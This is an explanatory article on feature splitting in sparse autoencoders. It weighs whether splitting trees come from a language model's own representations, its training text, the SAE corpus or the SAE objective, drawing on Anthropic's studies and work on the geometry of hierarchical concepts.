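# Do feature-splitting hierarchies reflect a language model's representations or its training data?

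## What is feature splitting, and which explanations compete?

Feature splitting is a pattern in sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts called features. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activity, a feature that responded to one broad subject often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for punctuation marks may split into separate features for question marks, periods and commas (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues named the pattern in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

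Repeating the exercise at several sizes makes it possible to connect the broad units to the narrow ones, and the result looks like a family tree of concepts. The tree might show how the model organises what it has learned, but it could come from at least four sources, only some of which are inside the model.

### Activations as sums of directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Later layers compute their outputs from this vector.

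The simplest hope would be that each number in the list stands for one concept. In language models that mostly fails: a single number tends to rise for a jumble of unrelated inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work instead with the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If concept 1 has direction w₁ and is present to degree a₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is

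a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The degrees a₁, a₂ can depend on the text in complicated ways, but the step from degrees to vector must be a weighted sum. One advantage is that a unit in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step, by measuring how far the vector extends along that concept's direction. The claim that trained models work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven.

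A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts then interfere with one another, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it.

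*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three concepts are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct values of t, 0 and 0, so two dimensions can carry three concepts. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, the same as if none were present. Superposition of this kind causes little error only when most concepts are absent from most tokens. Sparse autoencoders rely on this condition, which is called sparsity.

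### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the model's concepts or their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to estimate both from a large pile of activation vectors. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a set of non-negative activation values, one for each unit i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + tᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that determines which inputs excite unit i, tᵢ is a learned offset that works as a threshold, and b is a learned vector that the encoder subtracts from every input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those values:

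x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where x̂ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to unit i, and m is the number of units. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the pile of vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a number λ that the researcher chooses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing neat labels unrelated to the activation, while the penalty stops it from using many small values on every input. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its activation value would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the standard recipe fixes every dᵢ at length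 one. Later designs also aim to use few units at a time, but they often replace the penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only the k largest activation values on each input.

Many papers call the units of an SAE "features", the same word they use for the concepts in the model. Using one word for both assumes that the units match something the model represents, which is what researchers want to find out. Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption by following other researchers in calling the units "latents".

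The loss depends on a set of activation vectors, which researchers produce by running text through the model. It doesn't refer to concepts, categories or trees. Bricken and colleagues point out that it also doesn't refer to what the model does next with the activation, which matters when testing a latent. The text used to produce the activations is the SAE corpus. It need not be the text on which the model was trained (the pretraining text), although researchers often choose something similar.

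### Width, and an invented example

The number of latents, m, is called the SAE's width or dictionary size, and the researcher chooses it before training. Published widths run from a few hundred to tens of millions, and none of these figures is a count of the concepts in a model. The release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, warns that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, and Shi and colleagues repeat this warning.

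Suppose a researcher trains three SAEs, with widths of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, on the same activations from a language model. In the narrowest SAE, one latent fires on any mention of a musical instrument. The middle SAE has no such latent, but has separate latents for string, percussion and wind instruments. In the widest, latents for violins, guitars and harps replace the string latent. The instrument latent has split between widths 1,000 and 4,000. The latents that cover instruments form a feature family, and the diagram that connects them across the three widths is a splitting tree.

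An SAE doesn't record which latents are broader or narrower versions of others, so researchers infer these links by comparing latents, either by the angle between their directions or by how much they fire on the same tokens, and linking those whose match passes some threshold. To see why angles carry information, suppose the model represents every instrument with a shared component g, plus a further component for strings, percussion or wind. Each further component is a child increment, the difference between a specific concept's vector and its parent's. Suppose also that all four components are perpendicular and have the same length, and that the three kinds of instrument are equally common. With one latent for the whole family, the best direction is g plus the average of the three increments, and the reconstruction loses a third of each vector's squared length, all of it information about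 the kind of instrument. With three latents, the loss can be zero. Each of the three then has a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about 0.82 with the old broad latent and 0.5 with its siblings, while unrelated latents would have similarities near zero. Real families are much messier, but the example shows how a shared parent component can make the narrower latents similar in direction to each other and to the broad latent they replaced.

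"Tree" is also a loose term for the diagram, which is strictly a graph because its branches merge as well as divide. For example, a piano latent in the widest SAE could match both the string latent and the percussion latent, since pianos have strings that hammers strike.

Sometimes a broad latent remains instead of disappearing, but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. For example, the instrument latent still fires for drums and trumpets but not for violins, where a violin latent fires instead. This is called feature absorption, and it is closely related to splitting.

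### Four possible sources of a splitting tree

One explanation is that **the model encodes the hierarchy and uses it**. The model may represent "instrument" and "violin" as a broader and a narrower concept, and its later layers may draw on both when they compute a prediction. A narrow SAE would then capture the model's concepts coarsely, and a wide one would capture them in more detail. Anthropic's researchers first understood splitting in close to this way. Splitting trees would be most valuable if this explanation were right, but it is also the strongest claim.

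One explanation is that the hierarchy comes from the pretraining text. "Violin" and "cello" appear near many of the same words, such as "bow" and "concerto", and share a smaller set of neighbours with "drum". Co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other compared with chance, therefore groups words into kinds and sub-kinds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchical arrangement of vectors inside language models follows from these statistics. If so, the hierarchy would exist in the activations even if nothing pushed the model to reason with categories.

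**The make-up of the SAE corpus.** An SAE has a limited number of latents and allocates them according to the activations it is trained on. If those activations come mostly from concert reviews, instruments will account for much of the reconstruction error, and the SAE will devote more latents to them. If they come from running computer code through the same model, latents for instruments may never appear. The corpus also limits which distinctions the SAE can recover. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when two concepts always occur together in the activations, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, a tree drawn from concert reviews might show one latent for "violin in an orchestra" because the corpus has no violins in other settings.

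The SAE's training loss may itself favour splitting, since one specific latent can incur a smaller penalty than a general latent and a specific one firing together. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) distinguishes splits that introduce a new distinction from splits that only reduce the number of active latents. For example, two latents for "French" and "legal text" could become three, for French text that is not legal, legal text that is not French, and French legal text. The wider SAE uses fewer latents at a time but contains no concept that the narrower one lacked. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) concludes more generally that what researchers observe through an SAE reflects the tool's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

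The SAE objective can also make a continuous structure in the model look like a hierarchy. A model might represent the day of the year as a position on a circle, with no sharp boundaries. Each latent has only one direction, so a wide SAE may use many latents to cover the circle, each covering a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls this possibility tiling. Linked across widths, those latents would look like a family in which "winter" splits into "December" and "January". Such a tree would reflect a real continuum in the model, but its categories would come from the SAE.

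### Why "model or data" is not a clean choice

Bricken and colleagues asked, in nearly these words, whether splitting trees reflect the model or its data. They answered that activations depend on both the text that goes in and what the model does to it, so these explanations don't divide neatly into one group about the model and another about the data.

"Data" can mean the corpus used to train the SAE, which affects the SAE, or the pretraining text, which affects the model through its weights. By the time anyone trains an SAE, those weights are the only way the pretraining text can still affect anything, so a hierarchy inherited from that text is a hierarchy in the model. Showing that a tree mirrors word co-occurrence explains where the structure came from, but isn't evidence against the model having it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026)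 states this relation in its title. A language model learns everything it represents from data of some kind, and its later layers may rely on a hierarchy it learned from text statistics.

The sharper contrast is between structure that the language model learned in training and structure that an SAE would find without that training. Either the SAE's training corpus or its objective could produce a tree from a model with little or no hierarchy. Even a network with random weights gives different vectors to different tokens, so its activations preserve regularities in the input text that an SAE can pick up.

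All four sources could shape the same tree. Plausibly, the objective creates pressure to split something and the activations determine where the split falls, since the loss function contains no information about specific concepts such as violins. If this is roughly right, the fact that a latent splits as width grows is weak evidence about the model. The particular lines along which it splits are better evidence, although the SAE corpus also influences them.

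### Presence, origin and use

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the hierarchy is present in the activations, where it came from, and whether the model uses it.

Researchers can test whether a distinction is present in a model's activations by measuring directions, angles and distances among activation vectors, or by checking whether a simple classifier (a probe) can detect the distinction from them. Testing where the distinction comes from requires controls on data and weights, such as changing the SAE's training corpus, altering the statistics of the pretraining text, or repeating the analysis on a network with randomised weights. Testing whether the model uses the distinction requires removing or changing part of the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

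Researchers have long worried that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Between 2016 and 2019 they used probes to catalogue many kinds of information that can be recovered from networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), but it is still unsettled what can be concluded from those results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) insists on separating information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, because a property can be readable from the activations while playing no part in the behaviour. The same problem applies to SAEs, since accurate reconstruction and easily described latents don't guarantee that the latents matter causally (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). Interventions are informative because the SAE's loss doesn't include a latent's effect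 on the model's output, so if that effect fits the latent's apparent meaning, the loss cannot have built in the agreement.

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. The lowest three are that the feature's value is encoded, that a given kind of decoder can recover it, and that its direction has been correctly identified. The next three are that the reconstruction can replace the original activation without disturbing the model, that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected path, and that the whole account predicts new cases. None of these levels concerns a feature's origin, so a feature could pass all six and still exist because of word co-occurrence.

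Splitting trees add a further complication because they make claims about relations between latents as well as about the latents themselves. Suppose that suppressing the violin latent makes the model less likely to predict "bow". That is evidence that the model uses information about violins, but not that it uses the fact that violins are instruments. Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between showing that a component is causally relevant and showing what role it plays. They recommend deriving from the supposed role which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. In this example, if the parent latent plays its supposed role, intervening on it should shift the predictions that all instruments have in common but leave the choice between violin and drum roughly unchanged.

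## What did Anthropic observe, and how did it interpret the families?

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described feature splitting in a language model much smaller than Claude, which they built for study. The model had a single transformer layer and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They trained their SAEs on the 512 activations that the layer's MLP block computes for each token. The SAE corpus, which yielded 8 billion activation vectors, also came from the Pile, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the SAE corpus.

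In a one-layer model, almost nothing happens between the MLP and the scores for the next token, so a researcher can multiply a latent's direction by the remaining weights to calculate how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers logit weights.

The researchers then compared SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all with the same sparsity penalty. The smallest had one latent specific to base64, a format for encoding data as text, the next had three, and the largest had "many more". Arabic script also had several latents. In one of the wider SAEs, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context.

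To see whether the latents in each group also had similar directions, Bricken and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from all three SAEs and projected them into two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep close neighbours close. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic latents and many other groups. The map confirms that latents with related meanings have similar directions, but it doesn't establish a hierarchy. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances between clusters, and a cluster looks the same whether or not one of its latents is the parent of the rest.

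### Three latents for base64

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an image in an email, using 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, and the signs + and /. At width 512, one latent seems to fire on every token of such strings. At width 4,096, three latents together cover the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third in no obvious pattern.

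The letter latent and the digit latent predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so an 8 followed by a 9 becomes the single token "89". The token after a lone 8 therefore can't be another digit, even in a random string.

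This regularity is an artefact of how Anthropic prepared the text, not a property of base64 itself. The logit weights show that the model learned it and uses it in its predictions, so the digit latent reflects both the data and the model. But the logit weights don't explain why the SAE separated digits from letters. Digits and letters are different inputs, and their activation vectors might differ enough to produce the split regardless of how the model used the difference afterwards.

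The third latent's strong response to the token "ICAgICAg" was a clue to what it detects. The token is base64 for six spaces in ASCII, a standard code for English text. Each base64 character carries six bits, so four characters encode three bytes, or three ASCII characters. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated each latent most strongly and found readable ASCII text only in the third latent's examples.

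Nobody had looked for this distinction between encoded ASCII text and other encoded data, but it helps with prediction. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero, so the first character in each group of four must be A–Z or a–f, half of the 64 possibilities. The latent may still depend on something fairly shallow, such as tokens that are common in encoded text and rare elsewhere.

The three latents divide base64 in two overlapping ways, by character (letters or digits) and by what the string encodes (text or other data). A string that encodes text can contain both letters and digits. The latents' decoder directions are similar, but their encoder vectors, which determine when each latent fires, are less similar. Bricken and colleagues think this helps the SAE distinguish three closely related signals.

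### The mathematics and physics graph

For a larger family, Bricken and colleagues drew the links explicitly, based on the latents' activations rather than their directions. They computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on only the tokens where the first latent fires, then on only the tokens where the second fires. They drew a link if the larger of these "masked" cosine similarities exceeded about 0.4.

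Taking the larger value matters when one latent is much more specific than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific latent fires with strength 1 on 10 of them. Their similarity over the broad latent's tokens is 10/(√100 × √10), or about 0.32, which is below the threshold. Their similarity over the specific latent's tokens is 1, so the graph links them.

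The same property also makes it easier for latents to match. A latent that fired steadily on every token would match almost any other latent on the tokens where that other latent fires. The measure is also symmetric, so only the widths of the two SAEs determine which latent is the parent and which is the child. Bricken and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing some of its richness. A different threshold would have given a different number of branches. They also left out latents that fire extremely rarely, which they regard as a by-product of SAE training.

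The graph starts with three latents at width 512 that fire in technical writing. At greater widths, the latents separate subjects such as machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation, as well as "the" from "a", which tend to precede slightly different nouns. Bricken and colleagues call the structure "more complex than a tree" because latents at one width may both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

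Another pattern in the same study helps explain merging. Narrow SAEs tend to have latents for a token in any context, or for a context with any token. Wider SAEs have latents for a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in physics. That latent has two natural parents, one for "the" and one for physics. Such latents would fill a grid if arranged by token and context, and there is no single correct way to divide a grid into branches.

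The finer latents also make more specific predictions. Bricken and colleagues give these examples of words that each latent makes more likely after "the":

| SAE width | Where the latent fires | Words it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
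| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

This is the study's best evidence that splitting has something to do with the model. In these cases, the SAE divided activations in ways that affected the output, though an SAE could also divide them in ways that don't. But the examples are few and hand-picked, and they don't show whether the model has a dedicated feature for "the" in machine learning or adds together one feature for "the" and one for machine learning.

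Bricken and colleagues lean somewhat towards the view that the model has dedicated features, such as one for "the" in physics text. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, the score for each next word would be the sum of two parts: how well the word follows "the", and how well it fits physics. A dedicated feature can raise the scores of only the words that do both, which allows sharper predictions. Separate features would also favour those words, though less sharply, because adding scores multiplies odds. The researchers also acknowledge that their sparsity penalty may favour such specific latents, so split latents could instead be composites of simpler concepts.

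### The "true features" conjecture

From these observations, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" (their quotation marks) that an SAE of unlimited width would return. On this account, many of these features come in groups of similar features, which the model packs together in very tight superposition. An SAE with too few latents can't list them all, so it returns broader latents that cover roughly the same features. A wider SAE separates more of the same fixed set, and the splitting tree shows how the broader latents divide as width increases.

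In Anthropic's earlier toy models, described by Elhage and colleagues, features interfere with each other and so spread out more or less evenly, whereas real SAE directions clump. One possible reason is that related features often fire together. Bricken and colleagues suspect the more important reason is that related features have similar effects on the output. Their example is a set of features that fire on full stops in different contexts. After nearly any full stop, the next token is likely to start with a space and a capital letter. These features all need to promote such tokens, so they plausibly produce similar MLP activations, and their directions end up close together.

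The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In this model, the MLP's output weights compress 512 numbers into 128, so very different activation vectors can have identical effects on the output. Features with similar output effects may therefore have similar directions, but they don't have to.

If the conjecture is right, researchers don't need to guess the correct width, because a narrow SAE gives a usable summary of what a wide one would show. The conjecture would also explain why narrow SAEs contain many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a " P" that begins a word. These latents are puzzling because the model could learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using MLP capacity. Bricken and colleagues propose that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, and that the narrow SAE merges them. They did find more specific " P" latents in wider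 SAEs, but they matched them by manual inspection, not by measuring similarity.

Anthropic observed that the number of latents on a subject grows with autoencoder width, that those latents have similar directions and overlapping activations, and that in several examples the finer latents raise the probability of different next words. It inferred that this pattern comes from a definite set of features in the model itself, and that broad latents are blurred versions of those features. Its control with shuffled weights and comparison with a second trained model test individual latents rather than the links between them.

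Bricken and colleagues also did not find a point at which splitting stops. The widest SAEs in the study had 131,072 latents, 256 for every MLP unit, and rarer latents were still appearing as the SAEs got wider. They took this to mean that they hadn't exhausted the model's features. But splitting would also continue endlessly if the model had no finite set of features, so the observation is consistent with both explanations.

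The extra latents in the wider SAEs carry information that matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with each SAE's reconstruction, the SAE with 4,096 latents kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the one with 131,072 kept 94.5%. This gain doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting, because wider SAEs also differ in other ways, such as having latents for wholly new subjects.

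### Families in Claude 3 Sonnet

The families might have been peculiar to the one-layer model, which has a shallow grasp of language. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output.

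Anthropic measured closeness by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The eleven are close in direction to the original and stand for more specific things. In the largest SAE, the latents nearest to a Golden Gate Bridge latent include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still.

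The nominal widths overstate how many latents the SAEs used, because roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents in the three SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The San Francisco family grew at nearly the same rate, from one latent to two to eleven. A single chosen example can't support a general rule, but it gives no sign that San Francisco gained latents faster than the SAE as a whole.

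Some of the added latents cover new subjects instead of splitting old ones. The two larger SAEs have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, but Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the smallest SAE. They also found that rarer concepts generally needed larger SAEs. The 2023 conjecture is compatible with this if a narrow SAE omits some true features entirely, but then its latents are only a partial summary of the model's features.

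These neighbourhoods also mix several kinds of relation. Alcatraz is in San Francisco, people associate earthquakes with the city, and the Isle of Skye is related only in that it also attracts tourists. Templeton and colleagues found groups for vaccines and for particular diseases near a latent for immunology, but also a separate group for legal and social immunity, which may be there mostly because it shares the word. They found regions with different themes around a latent for inner conflict, but no clean clusters. Latents with similar directions seem to be related in a broad sense, and belonging to the same category is only one way to be related.

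Even the largest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of "all the features", and added, "if that's even the right frame!" In the abstract of a version posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

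In a follow-up published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested whether single latents cover the subjects that researchers name them after. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to each of several concepts, including brain science and transit infrastructure, then checked how often the matching latent fired on the relevant passages. The latents didn't match their labels perfectly, and the researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. They weren't sure that this explained all the mismatches. If it does, the family may be a better unit of study than any single latent.

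### Rarer features and continuous ones

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind both studies, extended the conjecture in two ways in the same notes from Anthropic. He first proposed that there is a definite set of features, but an enormous one. An SAE that resolved 13 million features had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare. He called these rare features a kind of "dark matter" that SAEs might never resolve.

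That estimate assumes that each thing the model can discuss has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues had already explained why some things might not, because features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A coffee shop could likewise be represented by a combination of more general features, in which case the San Francisco family might stop splitting much sooner than Olah's estimate implies.

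His second proposal is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Some features may be continuous, like the circle of days in the earlier tiling example. Olah suggests that if the vector for midnight on Tuesday lies between the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, the model may represent the week continuously. No direction along such a curve is more basic than the others, and counting each one as a feature would give infinitely many. Bricken and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that it might explain the continued splitting and that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question.

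Anthropic later found a clear case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The paper used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents respond to the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and for most counts, two are active at once.

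The researchers averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents approximate this curve, with slight kinks near their own directions. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that encodes one count with the average for another, the model changed its predictions about where to break the line. The model therefore represents the count and uses it, but the division into ten parts comes from the crosscoder. On their own, the latents might suggest that the model itself sorts positions into ten overlapping categories.

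Gurnee and colleagues found the same character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which is evidence against the idea that tiling causes endless splitting. The splitting they did see divided the latents by line width, which the model also has to track to know when a line is full.

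## Do language models encode categories and hierarchies as geometry?

Anthropic's evidence for groups of related features came from an SAE. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) did not use one in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They chose concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" in advance, predicted the angles between the model's vectors for them, and then measured those angles. They concluded that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a component at right angles to it.

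Their vectors are unembedding vectors, not the activations on which researchers train SAEs. A language model's weights include an unembedding vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and these vectors are the same for every text. At the end of its computation, the model also has an activation vector h for the text so far. The score of a token is h · u, and its probability is proportional to exp(h · u). Each unembedding vector belongs to a token that could come next, whereas an SAE's activations come from text the model has already read.

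### The whitened space

The model's predictions don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Stretching all these vectors along one direction and shrinking h along the same direction to match would change the angles but leave every score the same. Any claim about right angles therefore depends on a choice of space in which to measure them.

Park and colleagues make this choice by whitening the vectors:

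v = C^(−1/2) (u − ū)

Here ū is the average unembedding vector and C is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the vocabulary's vectors spread in each direction. Whitening centres the vectors on zero and spreads them equally in all directions. Park and colleagues use it to estimate what they call a "causal" inner product. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and a causal one puts concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, at right angles.

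They treat each concept as a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "tiger" and lies inside the set for "animal", which makes "mammal" a child of "animal".

### From a concept to a vector with a length

For a vector p to represent "animal", Park and colleagues require that adding any positive amount of p to h makes animal words more likely. Adding it must not change the relative probabilities of narrower options, such as cat and dog, or of independent ones, such as English and French.

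Adding p changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by p · (v_cat − v_dog). This change is zero only if v_cat and v_dog have the same dot product with p. The same argument applies to every pair of animal words and to every pair of words that aren't animals, so the whole vocabulary occupies two positions along p. Park and colleagues move the origin so that the non-animal words are at zero, then set p's length to the distance between the two positions. They expect this to hold only approximately in a trained model, with animal words clustered around one value and all other words around zero.

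The right angle follows from the same requirement. The child increment, mammal minus animal, separates mammals from other animals. If it had any component along p, adding p to h would also change the odds of a mammal against a bird, which the definition rules out. The difference between two siblings, such as bird minus mammal, must be perpendicular to p for the same reason. In a longer chain, each increment is perpendicular to the one above it. All of this assumes that the model has vectors that meet the definition.

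For a category with several exclusive members, such as mammal, bird and fish, Park and colleagues also assume that some text can produce any given mix of probabilities among the members. If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle. Four members form a tetrahedron, and k members form the (k − 1)-dimensional version of these shapes, called a simplex. Its sides need not be equal.

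### A worked family

Take a parent with two children in three dimensions:

animal = (2, 0, 0)
mammal = (2, 1, 0)
bird = (2, −1, 0)

The increments are (0, 1, 0) for mammal and (0, −1, 0) for bird. Both have a product of zero with the parent, so both are perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity of the two siblings is

(2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

Suppose that the whitened vectors for the words "dog" and "owl" are at the mammal and bird positions. Adding the animal vector to h raises the scores of both words by 4, so the odds between them don't change. Adding mammal's increment instead raises the score of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "owl" by 1. The mammal and bird vectors are similar overall, although their increments point in opposite directions.

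If a model's activations had this arrangement, an SAE could split the family as in the earlier instrument example. A narrow SAE would have a single latent in the parent's direction. The two latents that replaced it in a wider SAE would have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other and about 0.89 with the original latent. In a deeper tree, cousins would share only the grandparent's component, so they would usually be less similar than siblings. This pattern resembles the families that Anthropic found.

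The same geometry also allows a different set of latents, one for the parent and one for each increment, so the geometry alone doesn't determine which set an SAE learns. In this second set, every mammal would activate two latents, "animal" and "what makes a mammal different". Park and colleagues prefer this description because whole-concept vectors for animal, mammal and bird are so similar that an SAE may not separate them well. But the parent would have a cosine of 0 with each increment, and the mammal and bird increments would have a cosine of −1 with each other, so a splitting tree that linked latents with similar directions would miss this family.

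### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used Google's Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They kept every concept that covered at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun analysis on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, with similar results.

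Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for a direction along which the concept's words have similar values and are far from all other words. The theory requires such a direction, but with 2,048 dimensions and perhaps a hundred words, LDA could find one by chance. They therefore fitted each vector on 70% of a concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0.

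They also calculated the effect of adding the vector for animal minus plant to h. On average, the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word would rise by 5.13, while those of a reptile against a mammal would change by only −0.06. The reptile–mammal changes have a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the odds within many individual pairs do change. Both averages follow from the products between vectors and are the same for any text, and Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the full set of words, so the calculation is another measurement of the geometry.

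To test for right angles, the researchers computed the cosine between each concept's increment and its parent. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. They ran two controls, one that replaced the true parent with a random concept and one that shuffled the unembedding vectors. The random parents gave cosines far from zero, but the shuffled vectors gave cosines close to zero, as the real ones did.

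### Right angles from averaging

The shuffled result has a simple explanation if each concept's vector is roughly the average of its words' vectors. Let the parent p be the average of two equally long child vectors a and b. Then

p = (a + b)/2, so a − p = (a − b)/2

(a − p) · p = (a − b) · (a + b)/4 = (|a|² − |b|²)/4 = 0

The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. Suppose a is the average for "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and b is the average for "sandwich", "plank" and "rainbow". If a and b are equally long, each one's increment is perpendicular to the parent, even though the parent category is nonsense. After whitening, averages of equally many unrelated words tend to have about the same length, so this condition is easier to meet. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation for random vectors, which also covers groups of different sizes. They use LDA vectors rather than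 plain averages, but describe the two as similar.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on Gemma with five lists of unrelated words generated by ChatGPT. They found the same right angles and simplices as for animals. They found this geometry again when they kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. They concluded that the geometry is a trivial consequence of whitening in a high-dimensional space.

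Their argument is exact when the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy passes the test. In their example, the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. They represent blegg by the sum of its tokens' vectors, which doesn't quite work. If each vector has length one, blegg · (lant − blegg) is 1 − 3 = −2, but it should be zero. Using the average instead of the sum gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so their point holds.

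Gemma has over a hundred times more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. For models like this, Golechha and colleagues appeal to the fact that random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, their cosines are typically within about 0.02 of zero. But near-perpendicularity alone doesn't explain the result. If a child and its parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, their difference would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, which is why the random-parent control gives values far from zero. The cosine falls to zero when the child's words are also among the parent's, because the parent's average then has the same dot product with the child's average as with itself. Passing the random-parent control therefore shows little more than that the real parent's words include the child's.

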